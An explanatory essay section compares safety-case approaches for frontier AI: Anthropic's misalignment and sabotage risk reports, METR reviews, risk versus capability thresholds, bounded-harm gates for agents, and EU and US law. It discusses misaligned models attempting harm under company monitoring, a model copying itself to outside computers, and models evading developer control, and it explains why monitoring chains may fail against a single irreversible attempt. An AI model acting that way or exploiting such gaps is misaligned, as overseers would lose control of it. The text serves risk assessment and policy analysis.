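Anthropic has come closest to what Greenblatt proposed, and it grades its conclusions in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low "but higher than for previous models", and admitted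 errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In the September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the alignment risk as low rather than very low.

These labels don't show how much the risk grew. The same label covered two models although the second was riskier, and it then changed for a different reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low" but changed the grade because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. That reason is honest, but Anthropic could have informed readers better by giving a range of probabilities and widening it. The article's headline also shows that a developer could have excellent test results for a filter and still be wrong to rely on it, because the filter may not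 be switched on.

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has eight main claims. It combines how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm would follow, and how likely Anthropic is to prevent that harm. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, as a bounded-harm case should. For most reversible threats that arise inside the company, Anthropic argues that a harmful model would try to cause harm more than once, that many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors, that the monitoring would detect at least one, and that staff would then prevent a catastrophe.

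Words such as "likely" are hard to combine in a four-step chain of this kind. If each step has a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 66 percent chance. At 99 percent per step, it has a 96 percent chance, yet many people would call every step "likely" in both cases. The first step also gives little assurance against an irreversible threat, such as a model that copies itself to computers outside the company, because a single successful attempt is enough.

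As the commentary for security specialists points out, the report has no separate chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber capability, even though this capability accounts for more of the changes in the report than anything else. A gap of this kind defeats the first premise of a bounded-harm argument. A review of the company's policy and its February report, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had proposed a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would explain what it left out. The same review notes that the reports inform release decisions but do not automatically force any, so no published grade can block a release by itself.

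Outside reviews have added to what the public knows. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

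*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what the reviewers wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. A regulator that relied on such reviews would still want that right removed.

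Google DeepMind and OpenAI organise their frameworks around capability thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's levels, quoted by Habli and colleagues, concerns a model that significantly helps a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and "significantly" leaves room for judgement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm in numbers, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Those figures determine which harms the framework covers, but they are not a guaranteed limit on losses and have no probability attached.

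The AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since written or co-written several of the papers on the list compiled by Feakins and colleagues. One gives an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Another sketches an argument based on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. These papers are templates for developers to adapt, and they do not set a maximum loss. The institute's August 2026 incident report on the Mythos 5 tests may be as useful to people writing safety cases, because it documents a failed assumption about test scope.

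### How much risk is too much

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable chance of a given harm, whereas a capability threshold is what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that developers should use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They reasoned that estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to decide releases directly.

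Researchers have suggested very different risk thresholds. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. If the deployment lasts a year and the catastrophe kills 1,000 people, this is 100 times the highest frequency that HSE's withdrawn guidance tolerated at chemical plants, and 10,000 times the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Neither paper recommends its number, but the two differ so much that readers learn little from "below the risk threshold" unless the developer states the threshold.

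A developer also couldn't confirm the stricter figure, 1 in 10 million per year, by observation. By the usual calculation, that would require about 30 million years without a disaster. Running many copies at once doesn't help as it does with a spending gate, because a disaster in any copy is the event everybody wants to avoid. Developers have to infer the risk from capabilities and safeguards instead.

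When an agent has a hard cap, a risk threshold limits how often the gate may fail. Suppose an agent pays from an account that holds $20 million, behind a gate with a low daily limit, and any failure of the gate could cost more than $10 million. RobotCorp accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss that large over three months. The gate may therefore fail at most about once in 2,500 years, or once in 22 million hours, which is within the SIL 3 band. If the company kept only $5 million in the account, the agent could not lose $10 million from it, and the threshold would not limit how often the gate could fail.

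### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to asking for a safety case. Developers of the most capable models can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report. The developer uses the report to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

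A bounded-harm case has a suitable form for the report because it already consists of a limit and the assumptions behind it, but it would not be enough on its own. The report has to cover the risks from the model as a whole, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A cap on one company's refunds addresses almost none of these risks, and nobody can calculate a cap for some harms, including manipulation. A developer could use bounded arguments for the parts of its own operations where they work, such as the computing budget and network access of agents it runs internally.

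California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

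A developer could describe a bounded-harm case in these documents, but the law does not require one. The case would not replace the required assessments, because the developer has to consider incidents that bypass the case's limits. The $1 billion figure determines what developers must assess and report, but it does not permit or cap losses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A gate could help developers meet this reporting requirement if it raised an alarm whenever an agent exceeded a limit, but it would not detect an agent that bypassed it.

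None of these texts requires a retailer to write a safety case merely because it uses refund agents. The duties fall on the developers of the models, who know little about the retailer's accounts. The retailer could state its maximum loss fairly precisely, but it does not have to report that figure to these authorities. A contract or an insurance policy could fill that gap by requiring the retailer to state its maximum loss and the supplier to provide the evidence about its model.

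### Four approaches side by side

An operator may need several of these approaches at once. In a bounded-harm case for the refund agents, the operator would use a safety integrity level to specify the gate and the ALARP test to decide whether to lower the limit. The model's developer would make the safety case about catastrophes.

| Approach | What it claims | Evidence needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
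| Bounded-harm case | Harm stays below a stated limit over a stated period | A full list of the agent's possible effects, a gate it cannot avoid, and prices at least as high as the losses | The agent causes a kind of harm that the limit leaves out, or acts without passing the gate |
| ALARP | Reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth | The available precautions, their costs and the risk each would remove | The operator underestimates rare losses and rejects a precaution it should have taken |
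| Safety integrity level | A safety function fails no more often than its grade allows | Failure data and documented methods of design and checking | The function meets its specification, but the specification overlooks a danger |
| Frontier safety case | A model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Tests of capabilities and safeguards, with an argument that they cover real use | An ability or behaviour that the tests missed appears after release |
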